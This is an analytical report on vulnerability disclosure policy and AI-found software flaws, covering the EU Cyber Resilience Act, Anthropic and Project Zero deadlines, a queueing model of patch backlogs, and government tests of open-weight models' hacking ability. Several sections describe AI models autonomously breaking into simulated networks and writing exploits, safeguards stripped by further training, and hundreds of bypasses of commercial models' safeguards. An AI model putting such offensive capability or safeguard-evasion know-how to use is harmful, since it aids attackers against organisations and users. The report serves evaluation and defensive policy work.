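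ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether makers are complying. Its first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

### Open-source maintainers and stewards

The two volunteers who maintain the image library have no duties under the Act as long as they don't make money from the library. They may accept donations if they don't intend to make a profit. If they started selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, they could count as makers and take on the full set of duties.

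Foundations and companies that support open-source projects have lighter duties. The Act calls them open-source stewards if they give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. The PHP Foundation probably qualifies, since it pays developers to maintain the language. A steward must adopt a security policy that helps developers handle flaws and share what they learn, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. According to ENISA's guidance, that reporting duty starts on 11 December 2027, 15 months after the makers' duty.

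Stewards cannot be fined. The text first published in 2024 seemed to expose them to the largest fines because of a mistaken paragraph number, which the EU corrected in July 2025. ComplexDiscovery warns against relying on the original version. Small companies are exempt only from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for the early warning.

### Flaws in code that the maker did not write

From December 2027, a phone maker that finds a flaw in an image library must tell the volunteers who maintain it and fix its own phones, even if the volunteers don't reply. If it writes a patch for the library, it must share the code with them.

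The Act therefore places the legal responsibility on companies that sell the software, which have more money and staff than the volunteers. It also gives them a commercial reason to support alliances such as Akrites, because fixing the original project usually costs less than maintaining a separate fix. But the Act doesn't require companies to check whether others have already reported the flaw, so the volunteers may still receive duplicate reports and conflicting patches.

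The Act is less clear about who must report when attackers exploit a shared component. It requires each maker to report exploited flaws "contained in" its product. If a phone and a browser share the flawed component, the phone maker could have to report even if attackers have broken into only the browser. But the Act's explanatory text describes a breach through one of the maker's own products. ENISA refers makers to guidance that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2026.

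### Flaws that AI finds first

Software makers don't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. The Act's explanatory text excludes flaws found through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting, and *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) also distinguishes voluntary reports of ordinary flaws from compulsory reports of exploited ones. If an AI model finds 500 flaws in a browser and attackers are exploiting two of them, the maker has to report only those two.

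The surge in AI-found flaws should therefore affect the platform much less than it affects makers' engineers. From December 2027, the browser company will have to assess all 500, fix those that pose a risk and publish information about the fixes. ComplexDiscovery reports that the KEV catalog, which CISA started in November 2021, held 1,695 flaws on 4 September 2026. That averages about 350 a year, which the platform could probably handle even with typed forms. Its workload would grow if attackers used AI to exploit many more flaws, or if every maker that used a component had to report the same flaw in it.

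Makers and researchers may report unexploited flaws voluntarily, but the platform doesn't yet accept such reports, so they have to contact a national team directly. This avoids overloading a new system but leaves the EU without an equivalent of Gold Eagle for sorting large numbers of AI findings.

### Whether makers have reason not to look

The ban on selling products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities could reward companies for not looking for them. Suppose two companies are about to release similar routers. One scans its code with AI and finds 200 flaws, 20 of them exploitable, so it must delay its release to fix those 20. The other doesn't scan, knows of no flaws and releases its router first.

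Other duties make this a risky strategy. Makers must carry out "effective and regular tests", assess the security risks of their products and choose components carefully. As AI scanning becomes cheaper and more common, it will be harder to call a test effective if it missed flaws that a widely available model finds in an afternoon. Outsiders can run those models too, and once they report a flaw, the company knows about it. Much will depend on whether supervisors examine how a company tests its products or only check its documents.

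The definition of "exploitable" also limits the burden on companies that look for flaws. It covers only flaws that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions, so a maker needn't hold back a product for every bug that might cause a crash. But AI can help attackers turn more of those bugs into working attacks, and a flaw that was impractical to exploit when development began may be practical to exploit by the time the product goes on sale.

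Makers may also be tempted to avoid learning about attacks, because the reporting deadline runs only from when they become aware of one. A company that never investigates suspicious crashes could stay unaware for months. The Act partly counters this by requiring national teams to tell the maker when someone else reports an exploited flaw. Supervisors can also compare the maker's account with the date the flaw was publicly listed in the KEV catalog, although a listing doesn't prove that the maker knew of the attacks.

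Under the Act, notification alone does not increase a company's liability, but this rule doesn't protect the company from claims over the flaw itself. Unlike the American protection for sharing threat information, the rule has no expiry date.

### A file of exploited, unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts signed an open letter opposing the plan to make software makers report unpatched flaws to governments within 24 hours. They warned that hackers could steal the reports and that intelligence agencies could use them for spying. They wanted makers to report flaws only after a fix was available, and they wanted the Act to explicitly ban using the reports for surveillance or attacks. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and the Act's articles on reporting and confidentiality contain no such ban.

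The EU argues that early reports are useful because most products are sold in many countries, so an attack in one country is a warning to the others. Once warned, a national team can tell hospitals and power companies to disconnect a product before a patch exists. Delaying the report until the patch is ready would limit how many people know about the vulnerability, but it would leave those organisations exposed to attackers who already know about it.

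The platform is a less attractive target than a store of unexploited flaws, like those Akrites and Gold Eagle may hold. At least one attacker already knows about each flaw reported to the platform, and many of the flaws will have patches by the time they are reported. If makers reported 40 unpatched flaws a year and took 30 days to patch each, the platform would hold only three or four unpatched flaws at a time. Even at 200 a year, it would hold about 16.

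The early reports do not have to include an exploit. Makers give the general nature of the flaw within 72 hours, and the full description can wait until after the fix. Withholding details offers less protection now that attackers with AI may need only a vague hint to find the flaw, and a report on a product sold throughout the EU can reach incident response teams in all 27 member states.

The main safeguard is that a national team may delay sharing a report with its counterparts for as long as strictly necessary, for example while a coordinated disclosure is under way or when a fix is due shortly. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. In rarer cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA at first receives only a summary.

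These exceptions reduce the risk of a leak, but they also keep the warning from countries where the same attack could happen next. A national team that withholds a report will often have to guess whether the attackers have already started attacking those countries. By September 2028, the Commission must report on whether such delays have made warnings arrive too late.

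## How soon open-weight models match closed ones at hacking

Open-weight models will probably be much better at hacking by December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act begin. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In December it found that an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, at breaking into small simulated networks. Open-weight models seem to be further behind at writing exploits, though the newest ones have had little independent testing.

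### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. The first test had 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

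The second test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that does well on short tasks may still fail here, because it has to keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes.

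On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On the network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether models stall because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

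The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 in its own tests. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

The gap had been wider before. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 put them six to ten months behind.

### Reading a lag from pairs of models

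AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that scored about the same as the open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. The table includes a later result from December.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
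| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

A lag measures how long ago closed models had an open-weight model's current ability, but not how much they have improved since. Suppose the best closed models score 50% in March and 80% in April, and an open-weight model scores 50% in August. The lag is five months, and it will stay there only if an open-weight model reaches 80% by September. That 30-point gain may be too much for one month. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

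AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had only a few such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences, so the results overstate what any of these models could do to a well-defended company. This affects the lag between open and closed models less, since both had the same advantage. However, AISI did little to tune the open-weight models for the tests, and an attacker who tuned them more might find a slightly smaller lag.

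Open-weight models seem to lag behind closed ones by about as much at hacking as they do in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other organisations' data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months.

### Low costs and removable safeguards

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

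A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would almost certainly succeed. But V4-Pro stalled early, and repetition does not help a model past a step it cannot do at all. Low prices matter more to an attacker who wants to try many weakly protected organisations.

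A developer cannot monitor or ban people who run its model on their own computers. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the model's parameters can often undo this cheaply with further training.

The models that AISI tested had weak safeguards for attackers to overcome. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, so AISI asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Closed models can have weak safeguards too. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways to bypass those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models, unlike those of open-weight ones, can repair a safeguard after someone gets past it.

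### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the writing of exploits

AISI's July study did not separately report how well the models write exploits, but a public test called ExploitBench measures this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for the flaw, and has to write an exploit. Attackers do much the same when they study a newly released patch. The test covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit for 16 abilities, the hardest of which is running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can score well above zero without completing a single exploit.

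In July, AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits, while the most capable models completed 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). The table combines scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* with Z.ai's own result for its next model, GLM-5.3, from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

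| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, July 2026) | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, August 2026) | 54.4% |
| Leading US models (closed, average in July 2026) | 76.2% |

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

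The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model had solved any of these challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. But Kimi K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set, where models must find and exploit flaws in real software.

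Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. The company delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner told Baptista and Chen that Z.ai seemed to be the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as a reason for such a delay.

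### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability itself in Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October and released the parameters on 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises later in training, and removed both for the version it released.

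Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test. The test gives the model the source code and a compiled copy of software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to write an exploit that runs arbitrary code with the software's usual defences switched on. A version of the model that kept the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

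Moonshot's precaution doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the ability probably comes from general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. The precaution also did little to keep such abilities from the public, since Moonshot measured the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test. However, removing training data is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because an attacker would have to find suitable material and pay for the extra training.

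On 8 December, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first independent comparison with a Mythos model. AISI used three new simulated networks with stronger protections than The Last Ones. The details come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Network | Starting point and protections | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
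|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company's network, with antivirus software on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside, with one vulnerable website exposed and the machines patched | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, but once reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

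AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. It used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and the model refused nothing. With so few attempts, the models' true success rates could still differ somewhat. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would get one success or none in about 15% of ten-attempt tests.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as successful ones, one success on the first network would cost about $140, which is still very little for a break-in.

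AISI did not compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is newer and presumably at least as capable, so an open-weight model now probably matches Mythos Preview at attacking small networks. The preparation window for that ability lasted just under seven months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to 4 November. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, so the window ended slightly before their earliest date.

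Open-weight models may still lag behind closed ones at writing exploits. AISI's December tests did not cover this skill. Moonshot's 81% cannot be compared with ExploitBench scores because the two tests use different software and give the model different help. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have no independent ExploitBench result.

### When comparable closed models went on sale

Closed models about as capable as Mythos Preview reached the public sooner. By 23 July, when AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The leading US models also averaged 20 complete exploits on ExploitBench, close to Mythos Preview's 21 in the spring, although the testers may have counted attempts differently. AISI and CAISI mention public versions of the models they tested, so customers could apparently buy a comparable model within three and a half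 months of Anthropic's announcement. According to Maier's paraphrase, Moonshot said in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models "that have been public for at least three months", which also suggests that such models were public by July.

These customers did not get the models' full hacking ability. AISI and CAISI had switched off safeguards that stay on in the public versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models' strongest security skills. An attacker would have to get around the safeguards or pass as a defender.

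### Whether restriction buys time

In June, Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. A programmer had already set out to test this in *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things. The programmer collected nine flaws that Mythos had found, restored the code from before each fix, and built a test of whether public models could find the flaws without help. While preparing the test, the programmer found that several models could recognise all nine flaws when pointed directly at each one.

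Other models can therefore recognize the kind of mistake that Mythos finds, but showing them the right code removes most of the work of finding it. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, the small units that make up its code, and one contains a serious flaw. If a model wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions, the real flaw will be hard to pick out from about 1,000 false alarms.

GLM-5.3's CyberGym score is better evidence that open-weight models have nearly caught up at finding flaws, though CyberGym tests for known flaws and Z.ai ran the test on its own model. SecureWorld's *Alert*, which covered similar claims about GLM-5.2, advised readers to trust the trend but not the exact percentages.

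The evidence for restriction comes mainly from tests of exploit writing. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested on ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview turned them into complete exploits under the standard conditions. In another test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, while Opus 4.6, which is two months older, succeeded on 15. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making its model look exceptional. But the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results, and in July government testers found a similar gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models.

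Schneier and Anthropic can therefore both be partly right. Withholding Mythos Preview did more to keep attackers from turning flaws into working attacks than to keep them from finding flaws. Risky Business argues that restriction no longer matters much, because open-weight models are already very useful for many parts of an attack. That is true of attacks on poorly protected networks, but in July the best open-weight models still could not complete any browser exploits on ExploitBench.

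Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker needs not only a model's parameters but also software tools the model can use and enough computing power. Even heavily compressed, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. This is a small obstacle for criminals with the money to rent computers. AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro through a paid online service.

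Restricting access to closed models might also slow the developers of open-weight ones. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's public models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. The US government's science adviser had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in this way. If The Decoder's explanation is right, a model that few people can use is also harder to copy. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3% to 81% within about three months, after Moonshot did much more training, so any delay was short.

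### Open-weight models in defence

Defenders benefit from the same features that make open-weight models hard to control. A company can use one to search its code for vulnerabilities without sending the code to an AI developer, adapt the model to its products and rely on it for years. Access to a closed model, by contrast, can end suddenly. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin, so a hospital or software maker abroad could have lost the tool while fixing its software.

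Price also matters, especially to volunteers. Running 1,000 tasks like those in AISI's comparison would cost a maintainer about $12,500 with Opus 4.5 and $280 with V4-Pro. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. These totals warrant the same caution as Anthropic's, because AI models tend to overrate severity.

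Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to its break-in after closed models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations that write their own software and can fix the flaws the model finds.

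Open-weight models are getting good at reproducing flaws before they get good at exploiting them, which helps defenders somewhat because a maintainer can repair a flaw without a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at reproducing flaws while it was still well behind at exploiting them. Defenders will keep this advantage only until open-weight models catch up at writing exploits, and that gap narrowed quickly over the summer.

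### The next models

By December, OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, the network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to break into. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027. Moonshot was already comparing its model with GPT-6 Astra on 23 October. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months from that date, they would catch up with GPT-6 Astra between late February and late May.

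That forecast is less certain than the measured lags, because an open-weight model would have to make an unusually large jump. The jump would also matter more to defenders than the last one, because the two Doing Life networks contained a route that AISI had planted, while reviewers had found no way into Zero Energy. An open-weight model that could break into a network like Zero Energy would threaten even organisations that had installed every available patch, unless their staff noticed and stopped the attack.

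## What the programmes share, where they differ, and whether they are fast enough

Most of the programmes speed up only one part of the process from finding a flaw to installing a patch. Few can compel anyone to act, and few pay for repairs.

| Programme | Addressed to | Binding? | Stage it speeds up | Clock | Who learns first | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Open-source maintainers and selected organisations | No | Finding and reporting | 90 days, then 30 or 45 from January 2027 | Anthropic and its reviewers, then maintainers | Anthropic for the search, maintainers for most repairs |
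| Project Zero | Software makers | No, but it publishes at the deadline | Repair | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | The maker | The maker |
| OpenAI's staged plan | Maintainers and large providers | No | Repair and preparation | None fixed (two months for PHP) | Finders and maintainers | Each participant |
| Cryptography warning | Users of older algorithms | Mostly advice | Replacement | Mid-2027 for two companies, up to 2035 for others | Two AI companies and the US government | Each user and supplier |
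| Akrites | Maintainers and companies that use their code | Only on members | Triage and repair | None | Members and maintainers | Members and Alpha-Omega |
| Gold Eagle | Software makers and infrastructure operators | No | Triage and coordination | None published | The clearinghouse, then the maker | The US government, without new money |
| CISA directive | US civilian agencies | Yes | Installation | 3 days to the next major upgrade | Everyone, since the flaws are usually public | The agencies |
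| British and Indian advice | Organisations of all kinds | Mostly not | Installation | As soon as possible in Britain, 12 hours to 5 days in India | Everyone, since the flaws are usually public | The organisations |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers selling in the EU | Yes | Reporting, and repair from December 2027 | 24 hours to report an attack, no fixed time to patch | The maker, then EU authorities | Makers and their customers |

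### What the programmes assume

Nearly all the programmes assume that defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers find them. Glasswing gives selected organisations a head start, but this helps little if they spend that time waiting for patches. OpenAI's plan protects users only if nobody else finds the same flaw while the maintainers prepare a fix.

They also assume that someone will write the patch. Gold Eagle can put a flaw at the top of its list and CISA can order an agency to install the update, but neither can get a fix from a project that its maintainers have abandoned. Akrites and the other alliances that lend or hire engineers address this directly. The Cyber Resilience Act will make the companies that sell the software responsible for fixing it.

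Some of the rules conflict. Under OpenAI's plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw early, and governments become involved at the third stage. But if attackers start using the flaw during the embargo, a company that sells a product containing it may have to tell EU authorities within 24 hours of finding out, whatever the maintainers want. The national team that receives the report can delay passing it to other countries, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

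### Shorter deadlines for overworked maintainers

Three days after Project Zero announced its new schedule, Anthropic cut its 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that AI now helps to write fixes, and says it is seeing more cases of several people finding the same flaw. It also gave maintainers another 30 days before it publishes serious flaws that were already past the 90-day deadline.

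Anthropic acknowledges that this may put more pressure on maintainers, some of whom had already asked it to send reports more slowly. To limit that pressure, it agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. If a project can repair four flaws a month, Anthropic can send it 12 at once under a 90-day deadline and expect all of them to be repaired in time. Under a 30-day deadline it can send only four, and it holds the other eight with no deadline. Attackers can find those eight just as easily in the meantime, so the shorter deadline helps users only if it leads the project to repair more flaws each month or to repair the most dangerous ones first.

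Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes several exceptions to its deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. Anthropic will also agree on separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an outside check, and it is unclear how many of them are exempt for this reason.

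After a patch is released, Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, whereas Project Zero no longer gives users any extra time. Anthropic's delay probably still helps against attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, but there are fewer such attackers each month.

They also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero uses one deadline for all its reports. Some software makers objected that engineers would then fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones from other finders. A large company can tolerate this if it receives only substantial flaws from Project Zero. Anthropic's separate deadlines make more sense for two volunteers with a hundred AI reports of mixed quality.

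### A model of the backlog

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses the mathematics of queues to describe what happens when AI finds flaws faster than people repair them. The model starts with the flaws in a system that nobody has found yet, whose number is U:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here η is the number of flaws that new code, updates and configuration mistakes add each week, and d is the number that people or AI find. Developers also remove χ flaws a week without ever noticing them, for example by deleting an old feature. The number found depends on how many there are to find:

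d = k × λ × U

Without AI, people would find a share λ of the hidden flaws each week. This share rises with the effort they spend, the quality of their tests and the amount of code exposed to attack. AI multiplies it by k. Only a fraction θ of the findings are worth fixing, so the number that joins the repair queue each week is a = θ × d. If developers can repair μ flaws a week, the backlog B changes as follows:

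dB/dt = a − min(B, μ)

The backlog grows whenever arrivals (a) exceed capacity (μ), and it grows without limit if they stay above capacity. For a given stock of hidden flaws, developers start to fall behind when k exceeds μ / (θ × λ × U).

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, people find 1% of them a week, half of those are worth fixing, and the developers can repair eight a week. Without AI, about five flaws a week need repair and the developers keep up. They fall behind if AI makes discovery more than 1.6 times as fast. At four times the speed, 20 flaws need repair in the first week and the backlog grows by 12.

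The backlog then depends on how many flaws new code adds. If it adds six a week, AI gradually uses up the stock of hidden flaws, and the backlog peaks at about 150 after seven months and disappears after about 19 months. If it adds 20 a week, arrivals eventually settle at ten a week, two more than the developers can repair, and the backlog keeps growing. Faster discovery mainly brings the work forward, while the long-run size of the backlog depends on how many flaws developers add and how many they can repair.

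Overload also makes triage worse. Faghani divides the number of arriving flaws by the number that staff can assess, which gives the load L, and defines the quality of triage as:

Q = 1 / (1 + γ × max(L − 1, 0))

The constant γ sets how much quality falls when staff have too much work. If γ is 1 and twice as many flaws arrive as staff can assess, quality falls to one half, and dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. Something similar happened at NIST in April, when it moved its entire pre-March backlog to the lowest priority, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*.

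Users are exposed from the moment an exploit exists until the repair is complete:

Ω = max(0, T − δ/m)

T is the repair time, δ is the time attackers would need to build an exploit without AI, and m is how much AI speeds them up. If a repair takes 40 days and an exploit takes 30, users are exposed for 10 days. If AI makes exploit writing ten times as fast, they are exposed for 37 days. The model also weights each flaw's exposure by how easily attackers can use the flaw and how important the system is, then divides by the quality of triage, so halving the quality doubles the weighted exposure.

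The last part of the model covers how an attack spreads from one system to the next. It spreads more easily when the link between two systems is strong, when little separates them and when the second has a large backlog. The attack keeps spreading if compromised systems infect others faster than defenders can isolate them. A growing backlog can therefore let a break-in that would have stayed local spread across a whole network.

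### What the simulation found

Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with AI making discovery up to ten times as fast. Backlogs and break-ins both rose as discovery sped up. The table shows the effect of three defences when discovery was eight times as fast, in a network where a few hubs have most of the connections. Each result is an average of 32 runs.

| Defence | Average backlog | Share of the network compromised, weighted by importance | Steps until a fifth is compromised |
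|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the repair capacity | 0.33 | 66% | 2.4 |
| Links between systems weakened by 60% | 0.88 | 83% | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.34 | 62% | 2.4 |

Faghani concludes that separating systems can do more than faster repair in networks with hubs. But in these results, doubling the repair capacity did better than separation on every measure. Combining the two led to the fewest break-ins, though only by a small margin. In all three cases, the simulated attackers took over a fifth of the network within about two steps, which left repair teams little time to make a difference.

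The numbers are invented inputs, as Faghani acknowledges, and don't estimate how often real companies get hacked. In the model, a flaw is harmless until defenders find it and add it to the backlog, but in reality an attacker may find it first. The model is therefore useful for understanding how queues grow, but not for deciding whether a company should search for fewer flaws.

### The backlog of Anthropic's reports

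Anthropic's dashboard gives rough values for two of the quantities in the model. Over the 164 days from 22 May to 2 November 2026, the number of reports to maintainers rose from 1,596 to 5,087 and the number of known patches from 97 to 629, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. The number of reports without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers would have needed almost four years to patch the rest at the same rate.

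This overstates the real backlog. Some reports are wrong or describe flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and Anthropic misses some patches. A flaw reported in late October could hardly have had a patch by 2 November. Maintainers could also have managed more than three patches a day, because they were fixing flaws from other finders during the same months and may have considered those more urgent.

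However, the number of distinct new reports may have been higher than 21 a day. In November Anthropic stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings, while the May total probably still included some duplicates.

Maintainers may be falling behind even if Anthropic counted only half of their patches. In that case, they would have released between six and seven a day, which would be enough to keep up only if no more than about 30% of the reports needed a fix. At curl, 41 of 45 reports needed one, but only five of those 41 were vulnerabilities. The backlog of bugs is therefore almost certainly growing, but the backlog of exploitable flaws may be growing much more slowly or not at all.

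The total also doesn't show the large differences between projects. Reports often arrive in batches, and other companies scan the same popular code, so many teams that could handle the average of about one report a month (21 a day across 680 projects) may still fall behind. Each project has its own queue, so spare time in one doesn't shorten the wait in another unless a body such as Akrites can move engineers between them.

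### Browsers, server libraries and industrial devices

Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at various hacking tasks. The gap may be just as short for writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that Z.ai's model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai released its model's parameters less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

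The table compares this window with the time needed to patch three kinds of product. The totals are rough because they combine figures from different samples. The approval time and the yearly shutdown for the industrial device are assumptions.

| Step | Browser that updates itself | Server library | Industrial device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, repair and release | 1 to 2 days | 96 to 119 days | About 110 days |
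| Approval by the device maker | None | None | 60 days |
| Installation | About 27 days for half of users | 43 days | Up to a year, until the next planned shutdown |
| Total | About a month | 4½ to 5½ months | 5½ to 17½ months |
| Fits a window of 4 to 7 months? | Yes | Only if the window is long | Rarely |

The browser's first figure comes from Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), which describes how the company triages and fixes flaws in Chrome, then tests and releases the fixes. The slowest step is then waiting for users to restart the browser. Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, and on a Mac the browser already restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open. Chrome has also moved to releasing a new version every two weeks. According to Chrome for Developers' *Fresher features, faster fixes*, this shortens the time between a fix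 appearing in the public code and reaching users.

A browser can therefore receive many rounds of repairs within one window, but its users also have much less time to install each public fix before attackers build an exploit from it. Fast updates don't help against a flaw that attackers find first. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Faris, 2026) describes a Chinese hacking group that used two flaws in Chrome and one in Windows on 3 and 4 September, before patches existed. Two other Chinese groups had used the same combination.

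For the server library, the first figure is the median time from report to fix in the Zero Day Initiative's cases, and the second is Verizon's median time for installing patches for flaws under attack. Half of all cases take longer than these medians, and many organisations never finish patching. The total also assumes that someone reports the flaw on the first day of the window. If Anthropic finds the flaw in the third month and the finding then waits for a reviewer, even a seven-month window is too short.

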